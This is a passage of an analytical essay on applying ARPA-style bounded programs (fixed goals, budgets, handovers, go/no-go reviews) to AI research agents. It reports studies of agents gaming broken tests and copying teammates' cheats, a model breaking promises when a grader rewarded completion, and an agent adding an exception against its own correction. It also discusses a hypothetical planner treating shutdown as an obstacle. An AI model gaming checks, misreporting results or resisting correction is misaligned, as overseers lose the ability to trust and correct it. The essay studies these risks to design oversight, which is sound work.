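The program manager's search is bounded too, since it has to produce a program that the agency's leaders will fund before the manager's term ends. "Find a battery problem worth $30 million by next spring" is a bounded task, even though nobody knows what the answer will be. This is a reason to doubt that the projects can be bounded only because the manager above them is an open-ended explorer.

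Drexler treats AI planning the same way. In his open agency model, some AI systems produce competing proposals, others criticize them to inform the choice, and others carry out the chosen proposal. A proposal can be highly original even though the system that wrote it has no power to carry it out.

An AI planner may recommend itself for the job. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when an AI is asked for the best plan, the AI itself is an unusually effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it act. Human managers face a similar temptation to recommend work they could later profit from. ARPA-H's restrictions on former managers help guard against this.

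The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader case against separating thought from action in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. "Tool" AIs only answer questions, while "agent" AIs also act. He argues that agents should learn faster because they can choose which data to collect. A medical trial that analyzes its results as they arrive, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Agents also don't have to wait for human approval. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, a faster AI can at most double the speed of the whole process.

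The point about learning is convincing, but it applies to AIs that only give advice. An ARPA performer chooses its own experiments and changes them as results come in, but it works under an agreement that ends. An AI agent could do the same for eighteen months and then stop.

Speed is a more serious difficulty for bounded work. If a team works for 24 months and then waits one month for a review, the review takes up 4 percent of the total time. If AI cuts the 24 months of work to one, the same review takes up half the total time, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

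Drexler argued in 2019 that people can set goals for AI research and monitor it from outside, without approving each step. He also thought that strategic decisions are seldom urgent enough that people must hand them over to an AI. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer excellent options for a person to choose from.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that this would last. He argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The ARPA agencies suggest one reason. Members of Congress know less than a program manager about antibodies or batteries, but hardly anyone thinks they should lose the power to cancel a program. They have that power because they answer to the public whose money it is. A private company under pressure from its competitors has less reason to keep a slow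 human in charge.

### Who decides to continue?

DARPA continues after its programs end, and it has supported some fields for decades. After the Strategic Computing Initiative failed to produce machine intelligence, the agency returned to driverless vehicles and software for understanding language. An outside observer might well see a single agent pursuing the same aim after every setback. Drexler himself accepts that organizations can be drawn toward goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

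But a DARPA team that wants another program has to convince somebody else, who may refuse. Jacob Schwartz cut DARPA's AI funding when he took over the computing office, and the Army withdrew from the UCAR helicopter program before the aircraft flew. By contrast, an agent that renews its own work makes that decision alone, and it already favors continuing.

Fixed terms make managers less accountable for how their programs turn out, which is a weakness if the aim is to get good programs. But fixed terms also help prevent self-renewal, because a manager who is about to leave has less to gain from extending a program.

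The separation is far from complete. At ARPA-E, the official who chose a project also rates it and can recommend more time. Congress renews the agencies almost automatically. A renewal is a real check only if the person deciding can refuse without hurting their own interests and has information that doesn't come only from the applicant. The Army's decision on UCAR met this standard fairly well, but an extension from a program director who had overruled the reviewers to fund the project would barely meet it.

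### One cure program, run two ways

Even if every task in a research program is bounded, the agent choosing them may be open-ended. For example, a hypothetical program to cure an inherited liver disease has ten steps: find the protein responsible, build a test in cells, screen drugs, improve the best one, try it in mice, check its safety in larger animals, set up manufacturing, run a small human trial, run a large one, and supply patients. Each step has a budget and a deadline, and the workers on it stop when it ends.

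In one version, a single planner with the goal of curing the disease runs all ten steps. When the drug harms the mice, the planner orders another round of screening. When an ethics committee rejects the human trial, the planner commissions a report to change the committee's mind. If that fails, it orders a survey of countries with weaker rules. Each job is small and finishes on time, but through them the planner keeps pursuing one goal despite every obstacle.

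Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, would say that this planner wants the cure. In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it keeps steering back toward it despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever its inner life. He argues that success at long, difficult tasks probably requires this behavior, and warns that an AI very good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Even if every worker in the example is a bounded service, the planner is the kind of system he fears. Ngo raises a similar concern about an AI overseer that assigns work to other systems. It would need to plan over very long periods and could use those systems for its own goals.

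A single planner needn't behave badly; a decent person running the program would accept the committee's decision. A later review published with Soares's post makes this point about AI, which might pursue a distant goal but care enough about integrity to put it first when the two conflict. But the program's safety then depends on the planner's character, and the bounded tasks add little protection.

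In the other version, each step has a different funder, who decides whether to pay for it. A charity might pay to find the protein because it wants knowledge, while a company might pay for a trial because it expects a profit. When the mice fall ill, the funder of that step can stop, leaving the next funder with nothing to continue. Somebody may try again with a new drug, but only after persuading a funder who has seen the bad result.

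This protection has a cost. Imagine that a funder who reviews the program approves it 95 percent of the time if it is worthwhile and 70 percent of the time if it is harmful. There are nine handovers between the ten steps. The single planner makes this judgment once and sticks to it, while the independent funders each make it afresh:

| Who decides | Worthwhile programs that finish | Harmful programs that finish |
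|---|---|---|
| One planner, once | 95% | 70% |
| Nine funders, one at each handover | 63% | 4% |
| Two possible funders at each handover, either of which can say yes | 98% | 43% |

These figures consider only funding decisions and assume that the science works. With nine independent funders, almost all the harmful programs stop, but so do more than a third of the worthwhile ones. Adding a second possible funder at each step saves nearly all the worthwhile programs but also gives the harmful ones more chances. Society therefore can't maximize both the number of funders a researcher can turn to and the number of people who can stop a bad idea.

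The calculation also assumes that the funders judge independently. If they all rely on the same report, nine approvals may be worth little more than one. The same problem would arise if nine human funders all took advice from copies of one AI model.

DARPA's pandemic program was closer to the version with independent funders. DARPA, the drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration each decided separately about the antibodies. The makers of bamlanivimab didn't have to be indifferent to its success, because they didn't decide whether it kept its authorization.

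### Can every problem be divided?

Ngo doubts that people can divide all difficult research into bounded services. While writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. More generally, he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

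ARPA programs avoid much of this difficulty by dividing research at points where one group can hand over a result, such as an antibody or a battery cell. Within a project, a single team can keep the whole problem in mind. Team members have general intelligence and plenty of initiative, but their agreements limit their money, time and authority. Highly capable workers can therefore do bounded work.

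But the agencies choose problems that suit bounded work, so their successes are poor evidence about problems that don't suit it, such as understanding the brain. Even some problems that look divisible may not be. The parts of DARPA's Strategic Computing program, for example, did not combine to produce machine intelligence.

The teams also mostly accept their limits. A university that loses an award may complain, but it is unlikely to break into the agency's computers to restore its funding. ARPA programs are therefore good evidence that capable workers can make progress within limits, but weak evidence that limits would hold a capable worker who was determined to escape them.

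Since 2019, AI has developed in a way that partly supports each side. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The report had seemed to suggest that people would train a separate model for each job. A commenter on the post went further and argued that AI was moving toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

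Drexler's *Framework* emphasizes a different trend, in which developers increasingly combine models with other components in workflows with limited tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because one model can do many separate jobs, just as one scientist can work on a grant in the morning and review a stranger's proposal in the afternoon. The model would become a single agent in the worrying sense only if its copies carried a shared aim from job to job. That is easier with a general model than with a collection of narrow ones, so the people using it have to keep the jobs separate.

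Drexler's supporters also recognize a gap in his case. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recommends reading his articles in full, but it says he leaves some questions underexplored, including when people might still want agents. One obvious case would be a problem that is hard to divide into smaller tasks.

### What is left of the argument?

If all these objections hold, the original conclusion is too strong, and the record does not show that ambitious research can do without anyone pursuing the larger aim. Nearly every ARPA success involved people with lasting ambitions, and many drew on ideas from scientists with freer funding. The agencies also had open-ended missions.

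The record supports only the narrower conclusion that ambitious research, at least on problems people can divide and measure, doesn't require one agent that holds the large aim, controls the resources and decides for itself whether to continue. At DARPA, the aim belonged to the agency and to the people who cared about the field. The performers did the experiments with limited money, and other officials could end the work. Some officials used that power badly or hardly at all, but programs such as the stealth aircraft still succeeded under this arrangement.

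This is enough to answer the claim that an AI must pursue a cure without limit to help find one. People already want cures, so they can hold that goal themselves and give AI agents bounded parts of the work. The ARPA record doesn't show how much slower this would be than handing the whole problem to an AI, because the agencies have never had a worker that could take on all of it.

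## Which of these limits could AI research agents work under?

If people keep the larger aim and give AI research agents bounded parts of the work, somebody has to set the bounds. Each limit in the ARPA model has a fairly close counterpart for an agent:

| What is limited | For people in an ARPA program | For an AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | answers to Heilmeier's questions | a written task specification with a numerical test |
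| Money | funding for one phase at a time | caps on computing, spending and running time in each phase |
| Time | a manager's fixed term | a fresh agent that starts from a written handover |
| Authority | the agreement and the manager's oversight | accounts and permissions |
| Ending | a program that ends unless someone renews it | access that expires unless a person renews it |

Software can enforce some of these limits more strictly than any agency enforces its own. Others lose much of their effect because an AI agent has no career after the program and is easy to copy.

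### A written task instead of a pitch

An ARPA manager answers Heilmeier's questions to get a program approved. The same answers can serve as instructions for an agent, telling it what to achieve, what already exists, how much it may spend and how its success will be tested.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's research blog, describes a similar way of working. AI agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small language models. Each agent received a briefing that defined one behavior to fix, named the tests that would measure it and listed the rules. Before training a model, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the result.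 ARPA agencies rarely hold teams to their original plans this strictly.

The analogy fails when a target leaves out requirements that people take for granted. A battery team knows that nobody wants a cheap cell that catches fire, even if the target mentions only price. An agent may know this too and still optimize only for price. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated research runs at Arcadia Impact, warns that metrics often fail to capture the intent of a task.

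Chen and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were small, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The winning methods passed in all ten cases, even though they made the models worse at following instructions every time, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A developer might well have found those losses unacceptable.

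Judging agents by several measures helps. The researchers required the agents to improve on three to five tests at once and kept another test hidden from them. When the agents were allowed to optimize a single test, the improvement did not carry over to new ones. ARPA-E added lifetime and efficiency goals to its $100 battery target for a similar reason.

A specification should also cover what to do if the task proves impossible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked for a paper on each, with no option to give up. One agent had to invent a way to detect when a model's data had changed. When its attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. The researchers suspect that having no option to give up contributed to this, although a person might have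 started again.

### Budgets and permissions

ARPA-E's projects ran half a year over schedule on average. An agent's budget can be much firmer, because its operator can set an account to block any charge above $3,000. But people can still extend a limit. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, gave their agents five days, then added a sixth when the first drafts fell short.

Permissions can also limit what agents do. Chen and colleagues used the computer's operating system to keep the hidden test out of the agents' reach, and a separate program scored their work. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents full control of a virtual computer and access to the open web. One of the agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project's code repository. A human employee could make the same mistake, but whoever sets up an agent can decide in advance which tokens it holds and what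 those tokens give access to.

Agents are worse than people at planning within a budget. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for model use, and both agents finished with more than half unspent. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost none for writing the paper. *InnovatorBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar impatience and poor resource management in earlier models.

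A deadline makes people hurry because they know roughly how much they can do in a week. Kirgis and colleagues think agents lack this sense of time, perhaps because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly than agents do. Separate phases could help by reserving money for the final experiments, but only if the agent does not control when each phase ends. The researchers told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, then let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

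A time limit on each agent hardly limits the total work if agents can be copied. Five agents working for 48 hours do 240 hours of work in two days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine agents did 800 hours of research over five days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 an hour. A university team can't hire eight more researchers overnight, but an agent with permission to start copies can add eight more agents in minutes, so the cap has to cover all the copies together.

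A fixed time limit also becomes looser as models improve. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a pilot experiment in which people worked with one of two AI models to make a training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Anyone who switches models partway through a research program should therefore reconsider the time limit, even if the task has not changed.

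### A fresh agent with a handover

Agents can hand off work far more often than ARPA programs do. In Chen and colleagues' system, each of five agents started a new session for every method it tried, with a file recording its earlier attempts and their scores. The agents also posted their results to a shared forum. Without the forum, they achieved about 17 percent of the possible improvement in sycophancy, down from about 23 percent. The comparison used only one run with the forum and one without, but it suggests that written records preserve useful knowledge.

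A software fault gave Kirgis and colleagues an accidental test of handovers between sessions. It forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times. Each new session received the project files and a short summary of the error. The agent with more restarts did not produce a noticeably worse paper, but both papers were poor and a comparison of two can't establish much.

ARPA agencies also replace managers to bring in new ideas, but a fresh copy of the same model has the same training and tends to make the same choices. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one basic approach, which came from the best-known paper on the subject. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method under this rule did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy in a broader test of behavior. Handing the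 work to another company's model might be closer to replacing a manager.

Most of the personal effects of a fixed term disappear as well. An agent has no next job, so it has no future employer to favor, but it also has no personal reason to work harder as the end of its term approaches.

An agent can still pass an aim to its successor through its notes. If it writes "keep pursuing this compound until it works", the new session may carry on as though nothing had changed. The person in charge should write the goal again at each handover and use the notes only for results, failed attempts and unfinished work. People also have to be able to understand the notes. Each of the Arcadia Impact runs produced about 200 proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

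A handover could even improve the research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have given a problem to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. If a rule had required it, the new agent might have found a better approach, or it might have repeated the failed one.

### Renewal by a person

Ending by default is probably the easiest limit to copy. An agent's access can expire on a set date, so the work stops unless a person grants new access. Ending the work also doesn't require persuading a team of people to stop.

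Requiring people to renew AI agents' work would create too many small decisions. At the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues paid to run the model, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, plus the cost of the chips used in training. An agency can hold a meeting about extending a $2 million project, but it won't convene a panel to approve $960. Renewing one group of agents every two days would take about 180 decisions a year, and the person responsible would soon approve them out of habit.

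It would make more sense to let agents restart freely within a total budget and have a person decide every month or two whether to renew the whole line of work. The person would then make fewer decisions, each worth some attention. They would also need evidence from sources other than the agent, since agents sometimes inflate their results.

### A 30-day materials search

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a newer agency similar to DARPA, is funding projects in which AI systems do science. One project in ARIA's *AI Scientist* aims to improve quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. Their size and composition determine the color they emit. A hypothetical search for better quantum dots shows how the limits would work together.

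Suppose a display maker wants a blue quantum dot without cadmium, a toxic metal. The task is to find a composition that emits at least 80 particles of blue light for every 100 particles of light it absorbs. The company's best dot now emits 70.

| | Phase 1: computer search | Phase 2: laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 1 to 12 | 13 to 30 |
| Budget | $4,000 of computing | $2,000 of computing and 120 samples at $150 each |
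| Permissions | read papers and run simulations | also order samples from a robotic laboratory, using approved ingredients |
| Test | predict the color of 20 known dots, with at least 16 correct | reach 80 in two laboratories |
| If nobody acts | work ends on day 12 | work ends on day 30 |

On day 12 the agent predicts 17 of the 20 colors correctly and submits a list of 40 promising compositions. A person checks the predictions and approves the second phase. If the person had refused or not replied, $20,000 of the $24,000 budget would have gone unspent. A new agent then starts work with the list and a note on the compositions the first agent rejected.

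On day 19 the new agent makes a red dot that scores 95. A curious scientist might drop the blue dots and pursue the red one. The agent may report the discovery but can't use any samples to study it, because red is outside the task. The display maker can open a new task for red dots, but may lose some time by doing so.

The second laboratory is there because of measurement error. Suppose all 120 samples are really no better than the existing dot, at 70, and a measurement is typically off by 5 points. About 2.3 percent of the samples would then score 80 or more by luck. With 120 samples, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

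1 − (1 − 0.023)¹²⁰ ≈ 94 percent.

If a passing sample must also reach 80 in a second, independent measurement, the chance falls to about 6 percent. This precaution matters more for agents than for people, because agents can run a great many trials and report the best one.

By day 30, the best blue dot has scored 76 in both laboratories. In its final report, the agent recommends two more weeks. It may be right, but its access still ends. The display maker can pay for another search, accept a target of 76 or give the money to a different project.

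The 120 samples are the tightest limit in this example. A thousand copies of the agent could read every relevant paper in an afternoon, but the robot wouldn't make samples any faster. ARIA's *AI in Science* argues more generally that as AI makes hypotheses abundant, the bottleneck moves to testing them in the real world.

### Who sets the goals now?

ARIA's projects last up to nine months and receive up to £500,000 each. Each applicant had to propose one problem it was confident its AI system could solve and another that might be too hard, and to state how much people would be involved. This is a sensible design because a system that solved only the easy problem would reveal little about its limits. When it launched the call, ARIA (2025) said it did not know whether current systems could recover from failed experiments or would need human help with important decisions.

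The call attracted 245 applications, the most for any ARIA call, and ARIA doubled the fund from £3 million to £6 million to support 12 projects. ARIA wanted the work to start by January 2026, so most projects should be finishing about now. The applicants chose the problems within a format ARIA had designed, which reverses the usual ARPA arrangement.

ARPA-H has a more conventional program, IGoR (Intelligent Generator of Research), which it launched in May 2026 to build an AI system that helps biomedical scientists produce reliable results faster. According to Almeida (2026), writing for the company Granted AI, the program will last five years, in three phases, with about three Other Transaction agreements. Applicants must also submit a task description document. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* explains that language models will help summarize the first submissions, while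 human experts remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. ARPA-H is therefore using AI in the review and funding research to build it, but the teams that sign the agreements are human.

People also chose the problem in each of the agent experiments, even in FrontierML, which gives agents more freedom than most. The start-up Synthetic Sciences released it in November 2026 with 25 open problems in machine learning, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). The agents have to work out for themselves how to measure progress, and a hidden test measures how well they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which agents have to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published.

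| Work | Main limits | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | one fixed measure of success | the researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | a literature review, then up to 48 hours of experiments; about 30 minutes of training per method | the researchers, who also chose the tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues | six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate computing budget | the authors of the unpublished papers |
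| Owen and Bye | 3,000 hours of chip time per agent, with no internet access | the evaluators |
| FrontierML | 12 hours per problem | Synthetic Sciences, though agents choose how to measure progress |
| ARIA | nine months and £500,000 per project | human applicants, subject to ARIA's approval |

Agents still make many smaller choices in these systems, including which hypothesis to test. Kirgis and colleagues also list Agent Laboratory, an earlier system from 2025 that reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. People can intervene in the agents' choices by commenting between stages.

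### What do agents achieve?

Agents do very well when they can measure their progress quickly. Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers and recovered 97 percent of the performance that the model would have gained from training on correct answers.

In the August 2026 study, agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, and the improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas.

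The comparison favors the agents because the researchers each submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But a funder might accept that advantage if 150 attempts cost the same as a few days of a researcher's time. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, so on these problems people contributed mainly by choosing what to fix and how to measure it.

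Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented chips. Their early hypotheses resembled ones the human researchers had considered. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and then spent days refining what was left. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

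Those authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers who ran the study also say they doubt AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases matter less because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper. The small sample is a bigger limitation, since two papers can't represent all of AI research.

Owen and Bye's test suggests that a numerical target isn't enough to make a problem suitable for AI agents. Their agents had one and still fell far short of the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of that technique's improvement, or 15 percent after allowing for the extra training time its own method needed. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress. The human technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not fully match it. Chen and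 colleagues' agents could get a result after half an hour of training and build on published methods, while Owen and Bye asked for a new method. Both differences probably mattered, but nobody has varied them separately.

Results from November 2026 show the same unevenness in newer models. None of the five models tested on FrontierML reached the high-performance level on any of its 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523.

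METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold during one of ARIA's nine-month projects. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours.

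An agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do 27 hours of work reliably. Suppose a project has ten 27-hour tasks in a row and the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each. It would finish all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If someone can check each task and allow up to five tries, the chance of finishing the project rises to 73 percent. This assumes that the tries are independent, which is optimistic for copies of one model. Still, this improvement is a strong practical reason, apart from safety, to give agents work in stages.

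However, the check has to be possible, and agents may be worst at designing it. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an ARPA program, the manager chooses the problem and writes the exams. Agents can already replace some of a performer's work, but an agency that let an agent write its own exam would be relying on a much weaker skill.

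## Would go/no-go reviews hold if the researchers were AI agents?

Even when people set the test, a go/no-go review works only if someone can judge the result, the researcher hasn't gamed the test, and the work stops when the reviewer says no. Reviews of human researchers don't fully meet these conditions. ARPA-E's battery teams could bring a design's estimated cost under $100 by assuming a cheap enough factory, and most of the agency's projects that missed a go/no-go milestone kept their funding. Reviews of AI agents therefore don't have to meet the conditions perfectly to be worth keeping, but there are reasons to think agents would be harder to review than people.

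### Can anyone judge the result?

Some reviews need little judgment. If the milestone is a knee implant that carries a stated load, a technician with a press can test whether it has been met, no matter who designed the implant. The hard decisions are mostly about near misses, such as the hypothetical blue quantum dot that scored 76 against a target of 80. Someone then has to predict whether another phase would reach the target and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

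People could make these predictions themselves, but agents can produce much more work than people have time to read, so it is tempting to let other AI models judge it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt confident and scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers from outside the original discussion agreed with the original researcher's preference an estimated 77 percent of the time.

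Newer models are not necessarily better judges. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score below half could be bad luck, or the model could have consistently preferred qualities the researchers disliked.

Some of the models' errors would matter a lot in an ARPA program. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it was right on only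 about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Program managers make this second kind of comparison, because every team responds to the same call for proposals.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They often disagreed about whether a technique would work or how much weight to give its importance, and in 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal. The 77 percent figure therefore describes people judging fairly clear cases. It also measures only agreement, and researchers can agree on a proposal that would fail.

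### What a weak judge does to a gate

In the earlier example of ten projects, two of them good, each success costs $15 million if every project is allowed to finish. Suppose a reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad projects. Reviews then lower the cost per success only if the reviewer is right more than about 62 percent of the time. At 60 percent accuracy, each success costs about $15.7 million, and at 77 percent it costs $10.9 million.

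This probably overstates how well both the models and the researchers would judge a single proposal, because picking the better of two is easier than judging one on its own. But a less accurate reviewer is good enough when most of the money is spent after the review, as in the quantum dot search. If one such search in five would succeed, a reviewer who was right 56 percent of the time would break even.

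Models are much better at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had a separate agent write all the code, so the test measured only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

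In a go/no-go review, a model could usefully check whether an experiment was sound, and a person could decide whether the result justified another phase.

A reviewer who looks only at the result may also stop good work. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. The agent added an exception he had not requested, for changes that the model found abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. A reviewer who saw only that result would have abandoned the technique. Lundqvist learned the cause by questioning the agent. He suspects that it underperforms on tasks it dislikes, but the agent said it had probably copied the wording. This is one person's anecdote, and a careless human assistant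 could have caused the same confusion, but it is a good reason for reviewers to check how an agent got its result before they end a line of work.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A performer who knows the milestone can aim to meet it rather than serve its purpose. Human researchers do this when they split one invention into several patents to impress a funder. The risk to their careers, the law and colleagues who might object restrain them. An agent has no career to lose, and it can try a hundred ways around a test in the time a person takes to try one.

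*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of cheating in 17 experiments. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the problem.

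Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| the task alone | 7% |
| an empty team record, with an explanation of how work is accepted | 33% |
| a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row is closest to a published milestone. No teammate had cheated yet, but a sentence in the instructions said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of the 68 agents who worked alone and read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who did not read it. Vaid found that the sentence alone caused the difference.

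An ARPA agency can't easily avoid telling performers how it will judge them. It also can't promise that its targets are possible, since nobody knows that when a program starts. Vaid's broken test was deliberate, but an agent working toward an impossible battery target would face a similar choice between admitting failure and making its results appear to meet the target.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated themselves. One explanation is that the shared record showed agents a method that worked, however it was labeled. The label also mattered, because agents copied an identical cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. Many human frauds also spread through an office once people see that nobody minds, but they seldom reach nine in ten colleagues.

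Starting a fresh agent reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. Handovers that limit an agent's term may therefore also keep bad habits from continuing, provided the notes don't include the cheat.

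Cheating is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so relying on one company's models in every setting would be unwise. His own experiments covered only programming problems with a single broken test. He planted the first cheat in most of them, so they show how easily cheating can spread but do not measure how often it begins in ordinary use.

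### Why a good score may not be reassuring

An agent that does what its grader rewards will look like an honest one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that a grader rewarded task completion above honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. The developers' preferences were always the opposite of the grader's. If a copy's behavior followed the grader's preferences, it was seeking reward.

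In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive than the early version to what the grader seemed to reward. When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late version was the more honest of the two. A reviewer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

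The experiment is limited because its versions are not the o3 model that OpenAI released, and because the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. There are also complaints about current models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives the impression, not based on measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

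These findings complicate an argument for bounded work in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), which proposes giving agents tasks with a number that anyone can verify, so that even an untrusted AI can do them safely. This works when the number is hard to fake. The product of two large primes is easy to check, for example, but a program that passes all its visible tests may have been written only to pass them.

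### Hidden and independent tests

A reviewer can tell a team what capability it must show but keep the test cases secret. DARPA did this in its pandemic program, where teams knew they had 60 days but not which virus they would face. Vaid recommends the same approach for software, with a system that accepts work only after it passes hidden tests. Hiding the tests should help because an agent can't write in answers it doesn't know, but Vaid did not test this approach.

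The strongest hidden tests measure the result in several ways. In the August study of AI agents that reduced misbehavior in small models, Anthropic used an unseen set of questions, ran longer conversations designed to expose the misbehavior, and applied the winning methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. A method that only exploited the original questions would have had trouble passing all three tests.

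But hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, because an agent that submits enough versions may pass by luck, just as a poor quantum dot could. The reviewer therefore has to limit the number of attempts or write new test cases for each one.

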